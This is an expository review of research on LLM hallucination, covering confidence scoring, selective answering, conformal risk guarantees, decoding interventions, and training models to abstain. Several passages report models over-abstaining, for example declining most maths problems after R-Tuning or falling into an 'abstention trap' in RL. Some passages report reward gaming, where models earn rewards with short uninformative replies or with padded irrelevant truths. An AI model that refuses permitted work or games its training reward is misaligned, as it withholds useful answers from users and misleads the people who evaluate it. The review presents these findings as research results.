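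A simple instruction may not stop a model from abandoning right answers. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the share of right answers it abandoned fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%. Lee tested this only with short replies. A user who suspects an error will probably do better by saying what is wrong or supplying a source than by only expressing doubt.

### Missing, wrong and unread evidence

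Retrieval can also make answers worse. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from the supplied passages scored about six percentage points lower than it did with no passages. It could name Colin Kaepernick's team from memory, but when given passages that lacked the answer, it said it did not have enough information. When all the passages were true but off-topic, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The instruction was necessarily different when the model had no passages. The questions were also about famous subjects, so the loss would probably be smaller on obscure ones. A strict instruction like this prevents guessing, but it makes the model depend entirely on the search.

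How a system searches affects whether the model notices that evidence is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this by removing the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets, so that the model should decline to answer. On average, the model gave unsupported wrong answers to 12.8% of the questions with a conventional search, which also returns loosely related text, and to 8.3% with searches that require specific words. The researchers suggest that repeated failed searches are a clearer sign of missing evidence than vaguely relevant results.

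Wrong evidence is harder to handle than missing evidence, because it appears to answer the question. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited passages to support a wrong answer and placed them among other search results. Three small models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% of the questions despite an explicit instruction to abstain when appropriate, and 63% of those answers (about 26% of all the questions) repeated the planted error. The instruction led the models to consider whether they had enough evidence, but having enough evidence does not show that it is true.

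Models may also fail to read the right evidence. Pagadala and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool and put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. The models opened a page that answered the question in only 36–46% of attempts. When the prompt included the decisive passage instead of an unhelpful one, accuracy was 51.0 percentage points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching up to its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 attempts. This part of the study used only 25 or 26 questions per model, but a comparison on 100 questions also suggests that better search results are not enough. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer-containing documents found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only about half a point.

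Commercial search has the same weakness. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. Search raised accuracy in checking claims by 27–42 points. But GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 53.6% of the time from the short extracts on the results page, without opening any of the results. In August 2026, it confirmed a claim that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, citing an old article on the company's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

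Across the models that Walters and colleagues tested on a fixed set of search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. This does not prove that reading the page prevents the error, since models may open more pages for some kinds of question. A second experiment, with 50 claims about sport, gives better evidence. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was already in its prompt. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the number fell only from 16 to 8 out of 49. In its remaining failures on football transfers, the player's new club ranked above the old one in the network's upper layers until the last few, where the order reversed.

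A citation does not reliably expose these errors. When models in the same study answered an open question with outdated information and cited a source for it, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. A reader could have caught the error by opening the page, but would have been misled by taking the link as proof.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. For two "deep research" agents, which run many searches to write a long report, the figure was 10.7% overall, with 13.3% for Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.5% for OpenAI's. In tests of 14 models, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that factual accuracy fell as agents searched more, while surface measures of citation quality stayed about the same. Checking that a link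 works and leads to a relevant page would not reveal that decline, so someone has to compare the claim with what the page says.

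## Can doubtful answers be detected and held back?

Comparing each claim with its source takes time, and many questions come with no source. Selective answering instead gives each answer a confidence score and holds back those that score below a threshold. Models were poor at following thresholds stated in their prompts, but here software applies the threshold, so raising it never lets more answers through. The method's success therefore depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

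### Six ways to score an answer

| Confidence estimator | What the score measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability the model gave to its own answer | Token probabilities |
| Verbal confidence | The confidence the model states when asked | One more short reply |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct | One more short reply, with its token probabilities |
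| Agreement among samples | How often repeated answers match | Two or more full answers |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated answers spread across different meanings | About ten full answers, and a program that compares meanings |
| Probe | A small classifier's estimate from the model's internal signals | Access to those signals, and labelled answers for training the classifier |

On a multiple-choice question, token probability is the probability the model assigns to the option it chose. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared it with verbal confidence, the figure a model states, in four models that answered without reasoning first. Over two question sets, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, while verbal confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. Verbal confidence tends to bunch at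 the top of the scale. Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, where all four models got fewer than half of the questions right.

Token probability loses its advantage in models that reason before they answer. Verbal confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make for such models, probably because their uncertainty is spread across the whole chain of reasoning, while the final token reflects only the end of it. Many companies don't disclose token probabilities, so their customers have to rely on verbal confidence or repeated answers.

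P(True) treats checking as a separate question. The software shows the model its answer in a new conversation, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of each reply. Moon asks twice with the options in opposite orders and averages the results. The average is still only a score. It becomes a probability of being right after someone has compared such scores with a set of labelled answers.

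Repeated answers can reveal a guess, as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for one birthday did. But two answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by putting answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A language model makes that judgement. If p(m) is the share of answers in the group with meaning m, then

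semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) ln p(m)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. Treating each wording as a different answer gives an entropy of −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 1.09. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is 0 because all ten mean the same thing. Now suppose the model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib ten times and answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, six times and KRAS G12D four times, wording each answer the same way every time. Both measures give 0.67. Entropy over wordings therefore makes the model look less sure about Paris than about the drug, while semantic entropy correctly ranks it as more sure about Paris.

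Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, using open models from 2023. It reached an average AUROC of 0.79, while entropy over wordings, P(True) and a probe all scored between 0.68 and 0.70. The probe scored even lower on question sets unlike its training data, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to catch unexpected errors. P(True) improved with model size, so the ranking may differ for current models.

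For longer texts, the system splits a passage into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and draws three new answers to each question. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When one model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the system treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

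### Two answers can be enough

Kalai and colleagues tested a check that takes much less compute. Four frontier models answered each SimpleQA question twice, and each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The questions did not mention a penalty for errors.

Subtracting the study's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) from its accuracy gives the share of questions answered wrongly. For Gemini 3 Pro without the check, that is 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28. (The published scores have two decimals, so each result could be a point off.)

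| Model | Wrong answers, without / with the check | Right answers, without / with | Risk, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% / 9% | 71% / 61% | 28% / 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% / 14% | 49% / 42% | 47% / 25% |
| Grok 4 | 47% / 15% | 49% / 36% | 49% / 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% / 20% | 37% / 34% | 45% / 37% |

The check withheld about two thirds of the errors made by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. It also withheld 14% of Gemini's and GPT-5's right answers and 27% of Grok's. The judgement score used earlier for prompts (the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld) is 0.54 for Gemini and GPT-5, 0.42 for Grok and 0.25 for Claude. In the I-CALM tests, an instruction to say "I don't know" scored at best 0.35, although those tests used weaker models and different questions.

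Claude already declined about a third of the questions without the check. That probably removed many of its unstable guesses and left fewer for the check to find.

With the check, Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so the check is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. For GPT-5 the threshold is below a quarter. Also stating a one-point penalty in the prompt raised the four net scores by a further 2 to 5 points. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one, which may matter more than the lost answers to a company that pays by the token.

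Small models show a similar pattern. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) put each multiple-choice question twice to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, adding "I don't know" as an option the second time. If the answer changed in any way, the system abstained. Over four tests, wrong answers fell from 40% of questions to 20%, but the system also withheld right answers on about 9%.

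The models seldom chose the added "I don't know" option. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another option. Adding the option seems to have worked mainly by causing unstable answers to change. The benefit was smaller when models were more accurate, and Qwen gained nothing on CommonsenseQA, where it was already right about 85% of the time. The study used only 100 questions per model and test, and the models did not reason step by step, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

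### A threshold needs matching examples

The two-answer check gives only a yes or a no. A graded score lets the operator choose how cautious to be, but a score of 75% corresponds to a 75% chance of being right only if the score is calibrated. Moon therefore used labelled answers to convert P(True) into a probability by isotonic regression. This method estimates how often answers with similar scores were right, while ensuring that a higher score never maps to a lower probability. The software then gave the model's best guess only if this probability was above the threshold t.

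Moon compared this external threshold with the prompt line that had made 12 small checkpoints reply "I abstain" to nearly everything. The table below uses the scoring rule from the prompts, which gives t points for an abstention. A model that always abstains would therefore average t, and the gain is the average score minus t.

| Threshold | Coverage, prompt line / external | Accuracy on answered questions, prompt line / external | Gain, prompt line / external | Gain with perfect selection |
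|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 | 0.047 |

At 50%, the external threshold did better for all 12 checkpoints. At 75%, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the external threshold captured only a tenth of the gain that perfect selection would bring. When both methods answered the same number of questions, Moon found no clear difference in how well they selected which ones to answer. The external threshold therefore probably did better at 50% because the prompt line had led the models to answer far fewer questions.

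The labels in that test came from the same 500 questions, although Moon never used a question's own label to set its probability. The result changed when the calibration data came from a different dataset. With a conversion learned on TriviaQA and a threshold of 75%, the software answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored below a model that always abstains, and 0.071 below the prompt line. With a conversion learned on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the software was too cautious but still beat the prompt line at a threshold of 50%.

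PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so a score that corresponded to 75% accuracy on trivia may have corresponded to much lower accuracy on PopQA. An operator who calibrates on easy questions would then let through too many wrong answers on hard ones, and couldn't tell from the scores that this was happening.

The number of labels needed is modest. For the released OLMo 3 model at a 75% threshold, 200 labelled questions were enough to beat always abstaining, but 100 were not. Using all 2,540 added little. P(True) without any conversion did far worse than always abstaining.

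### What a conformal guarantee covers

A threshold that worked on 200 labelled questions may have worked by luck. Conformal methods account for that luck and provide a guarantee. The classic version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of answers instead of one. It scores how badly each candidate answer fits, finds the cut-off that would have kept the right answer on, say, 90% of the labelled questions (with a small correction for their number), and returns every candidate within that cut-off. For a new question from the same source, the set then has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

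A doubtful question produces a long list of possible answers, which is of little use to someone who asked for a drug dose. One alternative is to make the answer vaguer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto that makes a claim only as vague as it must be to meet a correctness guarantee.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, keep the single answer and put a limit on risk. Their method works with any confidence estimator:

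1. The operator chooses a maximum risk α, an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, and a list of K possible thresholds.
2. For each threshold, the software counts the labelled answers that would pass, n, and the share of those that are wrong, r.
3. It adds a safety margin to r. In the simpler of two versions, the upper limit is r + √(ln(K/δ)/2n).
4. It picks the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is no more than α. If there is none, it reports that the requested risk is unattainable.

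Suppose the operator wants risk below 10%, accepts a 5% chance of failure and lists ten thresholds. At one of them, 500 labelled answers pass and 30 are wrong, so r is 6%. The margin is √((ln 200)/1,000), or 7.3 points, which makes the limit 13.3%, too high to qualify. With 2,000 passing answers and the same r, the margin shrinks to 3.6 points and the threshold qualifies at 9.6%. The other version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the exact binomial distribution and would give a limit of about 9.3% with only 500 answers. The choice of formula can therefore greatly reduce the number of labelled answers needed.

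The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold it returns has a true risk of at most α. This holds even if the confidence score is poor, since a poor score only makes the method withhold more answers or report failure. The main assumption is exchangeability, which in practice means that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones and that the model and its settings stay the same. Moon's move from TriviaQA to PopQA breaks this assumption, as would a model update or a new group of users with different questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* also tunes a threshold on held-out questions but makes no conformal claim for it, citing such shifts.

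The limit also applies to accepted answers as a whole, so a system with 10% risk overall could have 3% on common questions and 40% on rare ones. The proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a margin that grows with K. The paper's pseudocode instead tries every observed score as a threshold and leaves K out of the margin, so as written it doesn't have the stated guarantee.

### Errors repeated with confidence

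A threshold cannot separate wrong answers from right ones that get the same score. About a third of the errors from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok passed the two-answer check, as did about two thirds of those from Claude. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not suited to errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, measured how common persistent errors are. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong and asked them again in other words, with other instructions and with other settings for picking tokens. If any version brought out the right answer, they classed the error as recoverable. If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, they classed it as uncertainty. The rest were persistent errors, wrong every time and never hedged.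 (Kim and colleagues call these "confabulations", a word that Farquhar and colleagues use for almost the opposite, arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next.)

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, without permission to say "I don't know" | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with permission | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, without permission | 34% | 36% | 23% |
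| Missed by detectors, with permission | 50% | 36% | 31% |

When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", most of its persistent errors moved into the uncertain group. The few that remained were the ones it asserted under every condition. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of these remaining errors on average, though their miss rates varied widely. Those rates don't account for how many correct answers each detector flagged, so they don't show which detector would make the best filter.

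In this study, an error is persistent if the model answers wrongly every time, even if the wrong answers differ. Errors could therefore count as persistent when a model invents a new date at each attempt, though a consistency check would catch them. This means the 4% is not a direct count of stable false beliefs. It also comes from two small models, and the share could be larger in a model that knows more and guesses less.

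Kim and colleagues found that detectors that read a model's internal signals (probes) caught persistent errors better than recoverable ones, while detectors that relied on the model's wording did worst on persistent errors. Cheang and colleagues found that internal signals did little better than chance on errors driven by strong associations. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both may hold because the two studies sort errors differently. Probes look worth testing on a system's own questions before anyone relies on them. Kim and colleagues also tried to correct persistent errors, but only methods that supplied outside knowledge had much effect, and even those fixed only about 20%.

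Kumaran's study suggests why asking the model for its confidence helps so little here. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each saw its own answer again and decided whether to commit to it or replace it with "I don't know". Verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Token probability showed no such gap. If verbal confidence were an estimate of correctness, it should have predicted the two about equally well.

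Verbal confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were a genuine estimate of correctness, because a model that abstains below some level of confidence makes decisions that closely match its confidence. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probability could account for in four models. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that read the model's internal signals just after it answered predicted its later decision about whether to abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only about 0.66.

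High verbal confidence is thus better evidence that a model will keep its answer than that the answer is right. Filtering by verbal confidence partly repeats a decision the model would have made anyway, and lets through the wrong answers the model is least likely to change. It is still better than not filtering, especially for reasoning models, where token probability is a poor substitute.

### Intervening while the model writes

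Filters act on finished answers, but software with access to a model's internals can also alter an answer as the model produces it. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer from a supplied text. A model computes each token's probability from a raw score called a logit, and the method adds a bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the text. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's odds relative to tokens that don't appear there by about 7.4.

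In one version, the bonus is fixed. In another, it grows with the difference between the model's predictions with and without the supplied text. A third version also gives a larger bonus to the tokens that seem most relevant at that point. In an example about the Great Wall of China, the supplied text gave a length of 21,196 kilometres. Ordinary decoding produced the older estimate of 8,850 kilometres, while decoding with the bonus produced the new figure.

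On questions where the text agreed with what the model had learned, Llama 3 8B was right 73% of the time with boosting, compared with 67% for the best competing decoding method. When the text contradicted what the model had learned, it was right only 35% of the time with boosting, compared with 87% for a method that suppresses the model's own knowledge. The Great Wall example is therefore not typical. The main results also omit ordinary decoding, so they show how boosting compares with the other methods but not how much it improves on ordinary decoding.

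Boosting adds very little computation, but it needs access to the logits, which rules out many commercial models. Too large a bonus also spoils the writing. The method targets unsupported claims rather than false ones, so if the supplied text is wrong, the bonus makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

Methods of this kind can also reduce errors by making a model say less. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on three models that describe images. Methods that made the models mention fewer invented objects generally also made them mention fewer real ones, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.70 on two tests. Only two of the six reduced invented objects on one test without losing real ones. One method also raised a model's mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered its science score by 10.4. Text-only models may behave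 differently, but anyone testing such a method on them should count both the true and the false statements it removes.

A more direct approach is to strengthen the internal signals that make a model express doubt. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the only clue is that it is not in the white one. The model should say it doesn't know when asked whether the pencil is in the blue box. On 300 such puzzles, it gave a definite answer 82 times.

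The researchers identified 20 features (patterns of internal activity) that were stronger when the model expressed uncertainty and pushed it towards words such as "might". Tripling their strength turned 30 of the 82 wrong answers into "I don't know", which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.7%. The same change had almost no effect on the model's numerical ratings of its certainty. Of 241 cases in which it wrongly gave a rating of 5 out of 5, only one dropped below 5, so the change would have done almost nothing to help filter out wrong answers by their ratings.

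Mazzaccara and colleagues applied the boost only to puzzles the model had already got wrong. In real use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and the study did not measure how many correct definite answers the boost would turn into "I don't know". Each puzzle's prompt also contained all the evidence, so the result may not extend to facts the model recalls unreliably from training. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a tool for finding the features.

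Kumaran found that steering the internal signals linked to verbal confidence in Gemma 4 31B changed how often the model abstained. But the signals for the coming decision were nearly perpendicular to those for correctness, so steering the model to abstain more would not be expected to target wrong answers in particular. To be more selective, a system would have to steer only when some other score indicated doubt, and it would then miss the same confident errors as that score.

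## How do these methods compare with training the model?

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also train it to decline questions it would get wrong. Studies of this training report large drops in hallucination, but many compare the trained model only with the original model given a simple prompt. A fairer comparison would be with the original model plus a good filter, with both answering the same number of questions.

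### Training a model to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, fine-tunes a model on examples that mark what it does not know. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a version of it for comparison in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

R-Tuning cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 53.1% to 33.5% of questions, averaged over four question sets, but right answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. These are relative drops of 37% and 38%, so skipping questions at random would have done about as well. The trained model also abstained on other tasks. The original model solved 83% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, while the R-Tuning version abstained on 91% of them and solved 2.4%.

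TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed labels. A reply earns +1 if it is right, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong. The model writes a group of replies to each question, and the software calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. A reward that only separates right answers from everything else gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. A three-level reward scores the abstention above the group's average, so abstaining becomes more likely.

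On the same four question sets, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. With the two-level reward, right answers rose to 36.7%, but wrong answers rose to 63.3% because the model stopped abstaining. Training also worked well with retrieved documents in the prompt. With them, the TruthRL model gave 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong answers, compared with 37.7% and 54.1% for the untrained model.

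### How abstention can take over

The same reward can push a model into abstaining on everything, which *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with four wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is −0.8, so the abstention has a positive advantage.

Even a right answer in the group may not change this. With one right answer, one abstention and three wrong answers, the average reward is −0.4, so training still favours abstaining. This happens whenever a group has more wrong answers than right ones, which is common for a model that starts out mostly wrong. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so the group no longer trains the model to answer. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, which used the smallest of three batch sizes, the model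 ended up abstaining on every question.

KARL bases the reward on whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one reply in the group is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no reply is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

This rule alone would still favour abstention early in training, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. For these questions, a group of replies containing only errors and abstentions has no effect on training, so the model has time to improve its answers. The second stage applies the KARL reward to all the questions. If the first stage uses only the simpler reward, the model stops abstaining and never starts again, because training can only reinforce replies that the model still produces.

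The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, as percentages of all questions except in the last column.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to abstain when uncertain | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 59% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 43% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 44% |
| TruthRL | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 25% |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 28% |

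Per hundred questions, KARL gives 7.8 more right answers than TruthRL but also 5.2 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

The prompt is the only inference-time method in this comparison, and it represents the others poorly. The prompted model abstained on just 6% of questions, and it had no confidence filter, second attempt or search engine. KARL had also learned from 19,200 questions in the same collection. But on biomedical questions from a different source, it still cut wrong answers from 43.9% to 9.5% without losing right ones, so familiarity with the collection doesn't fully explain its advantage.

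A filter might do as well as KARL if it were applied to a better-trained model. The model trained with rewards only for right answers got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. To match KARL, a filter would have to withhold 62% of those errors and no more than 24% of the right answers. The two-answer check came close on three frontier models, withholding about two thirds of the errors and 14% to 27% of the right answers.

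### Training and filtering at equal coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They set each filter's threshold so that it let through exactly as many answers as the trained model gave. Otherwise, a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy would look better than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, even though the second might also reach 99% on the 5% it is most confident about.

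At coverage c, they split risk into three parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the share of questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. G_ans measures how much the method improves the answers. It is the number of answers the method corrects minus the number it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures how well the method selects questions to withhold. It is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. A filter doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero.

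On TriviaQA, the original Qwen2.5-7B gets 39.8% of questions wrong, or 398 out of 1,000. TruthRL answers 72.7% of questions, so each method answers 727 out of 1,000 and withholds an answer on the other 273.

- Semantic entropy has a G_dis of 86.8%, so 237 of the withheld answers were wrong. That leaves 161 errors among 727 answers, a risk of 22.1%.
- TruthRL has a G_dis of 86.2%, so it withholds 235 wrong answers. Its G_ans is 6.1%, a net gain of 45 corrected answers. That leaves 118 errors, a risk of 16.2%.

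TruthRL had 43 fewer errors, entirely because its answers were better. It was very slightly worse at choosing which answers to withhold.

The same held on average over three models and three question sets. Of the answers that semantic entropy withheld, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's G_ans was positive in all nine cases and averaged 5.1%. TruthRL did choose which answers to withhold better than scores that need less compute than semantic entropy. Of the answers withheld using P(True), 74.8% were wrong, and the share was 59.5% for token probability. An operator without enough compute for semantic entropy might therefore still withhold answers somewhat more selectively by training the model to abstain.

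These results suggest training the model only to answer well and leaving abstention to a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). In the first stage, a right answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1. The second stage is ordinary selective answering.

They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. Each row of the table gives average risk at the coverage of the abstention training method named in that row.

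| Abstention training method | Its own risk | Untrained model with semantic entropy filter | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (0 for abstaining) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A filter on the untrained model did much better than two of the three training methods, but its risk was about 4 points higher than TruthRL's. Training the model for accuracy closed that gap. TAPS had an average risk 1.5 points lower than three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

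TAPS's average lead over TruthRL is less solid than it looks, because it comes from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model on which TAPS was 5 points ahead. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points behind. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, the overall lead shrank to 0.2 points. All three models are small and answered short factual questions from memory, so the result may not hold for frontier models or long answers. The finding that a strong filter selects about as well as TruthRL has firmer support, because it appeared in nearly every case.

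TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, since an operator can change its coverage by moving the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. Wei and colleagues were better able to vary abstention on questions with retrieved documents, where three rewards gave rates of 15%, 24% and 34%. Each rate still required its own training run.

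An operator can also add a filter to TruthRL, but the filter can only lower coverage, because there is no answer to release when the model abstains. At low coverage, TruthRL with a filter sometimes beat TAPS on two of the three question sets, so learned abstention may provide a benefit that a filter alone does not.

### Rewarding long answers that survive a web check

These rewards require a question with a known answer, which most requests for long replies don't have. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) checked replies against web pages instead. They collected up to ten pages for each training prompt in advance. During training, software picked out the relevant passages, and a larger model looked for contradictions between them and the reply. The reply received a reward of 1 if the model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any.

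An abstention contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer. To keep the model from always abstaining, training also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative replies.

With a suitable penalty, the method cut the number of false claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies by about three quarters while barely reducing the number of true ones. The biographies averaged 30 claims before training, of which 8.8 were correct, and 13.6 afterwards, of which 8.6 were correct. Chain-of-Verification only halved the number of false claims, though in biographies by an older model.

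On PopQA, the share of questions the model answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, mainly because it now abstained on 55% of questions. About 60% of the answers it gave were wrong. When the researchers made it answer every question, it was right as often as before, so it had not lost knowledge. Its average score on ten tests of general ability also stayed about the same.

Rewarding the model for the share of its claims that the evidence supported worked less well than the all-or-nothing reward. The model learned to add irrelevant truths and vague generalities, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of replies to open requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the score was 53.9.

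In a later paper, *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results. They trained several models with the same kind of reward and scored them on both the share and the number of supported claims. Across five tests, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 61.5 to 68.1, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 65.6 to 65.8. The score gives credit for removing false claims, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It is therefore uncertain how much this training helps Qwen3-8B.

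Luo and colleagues also found that ordinary abstention training works badly for long answers. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 30.2, because a model that can only answer or decline omits the parts it could answer correctly when it declines. Their own method trains the model to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable ones. It raised the score to 70.6.

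### The risk of teaching new facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks can make it hallucinate more. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions with their correct answers, its wrong answers on the four question sets rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its right answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. This is probably because training on questions the model could not have answered teaches it to answer whether or not it has the knowledge.

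*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which hallucination rose in proportion to the new facts a model learned. In Ackermann and Emanuilov's own test, fine-tuning on facts cut accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%. In a separate test, retrieved documents raised accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5%. The starting points differ, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. Ackermann and Emanuilov were also promoting a rival system. Still, the results favour keeping new facts in documents that the model can read and an operator can update.

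Reinforcement learning carries less of this risk because it mostly reinforces answers the model can already produce. But if the training rewards only accuracy, the model stops abstaining, so the first stage of TAPS isn't safe to use without the filter.

### Can training teach a model to follow a threshold?

An operator might prefer a single model that becomes more cautious whenever the prompt asks for it. Prompts alone had largely failed to produce this behavior, so Moon tried to train it by fine-tuning the released OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Some examples stated a threshold of 50% or 90% and showed the model answering only if its calibrated P(True) score was above that threshold.

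The model did not generalise well to other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. At a threshold of 75% it answered 1%, but when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, it answered at least 93%, so the learned caution depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

Training on four thresholds instead of two helped. Coverage now fell steadily, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The model almost never declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. But asking for a short reply still made the model stop abstaining.

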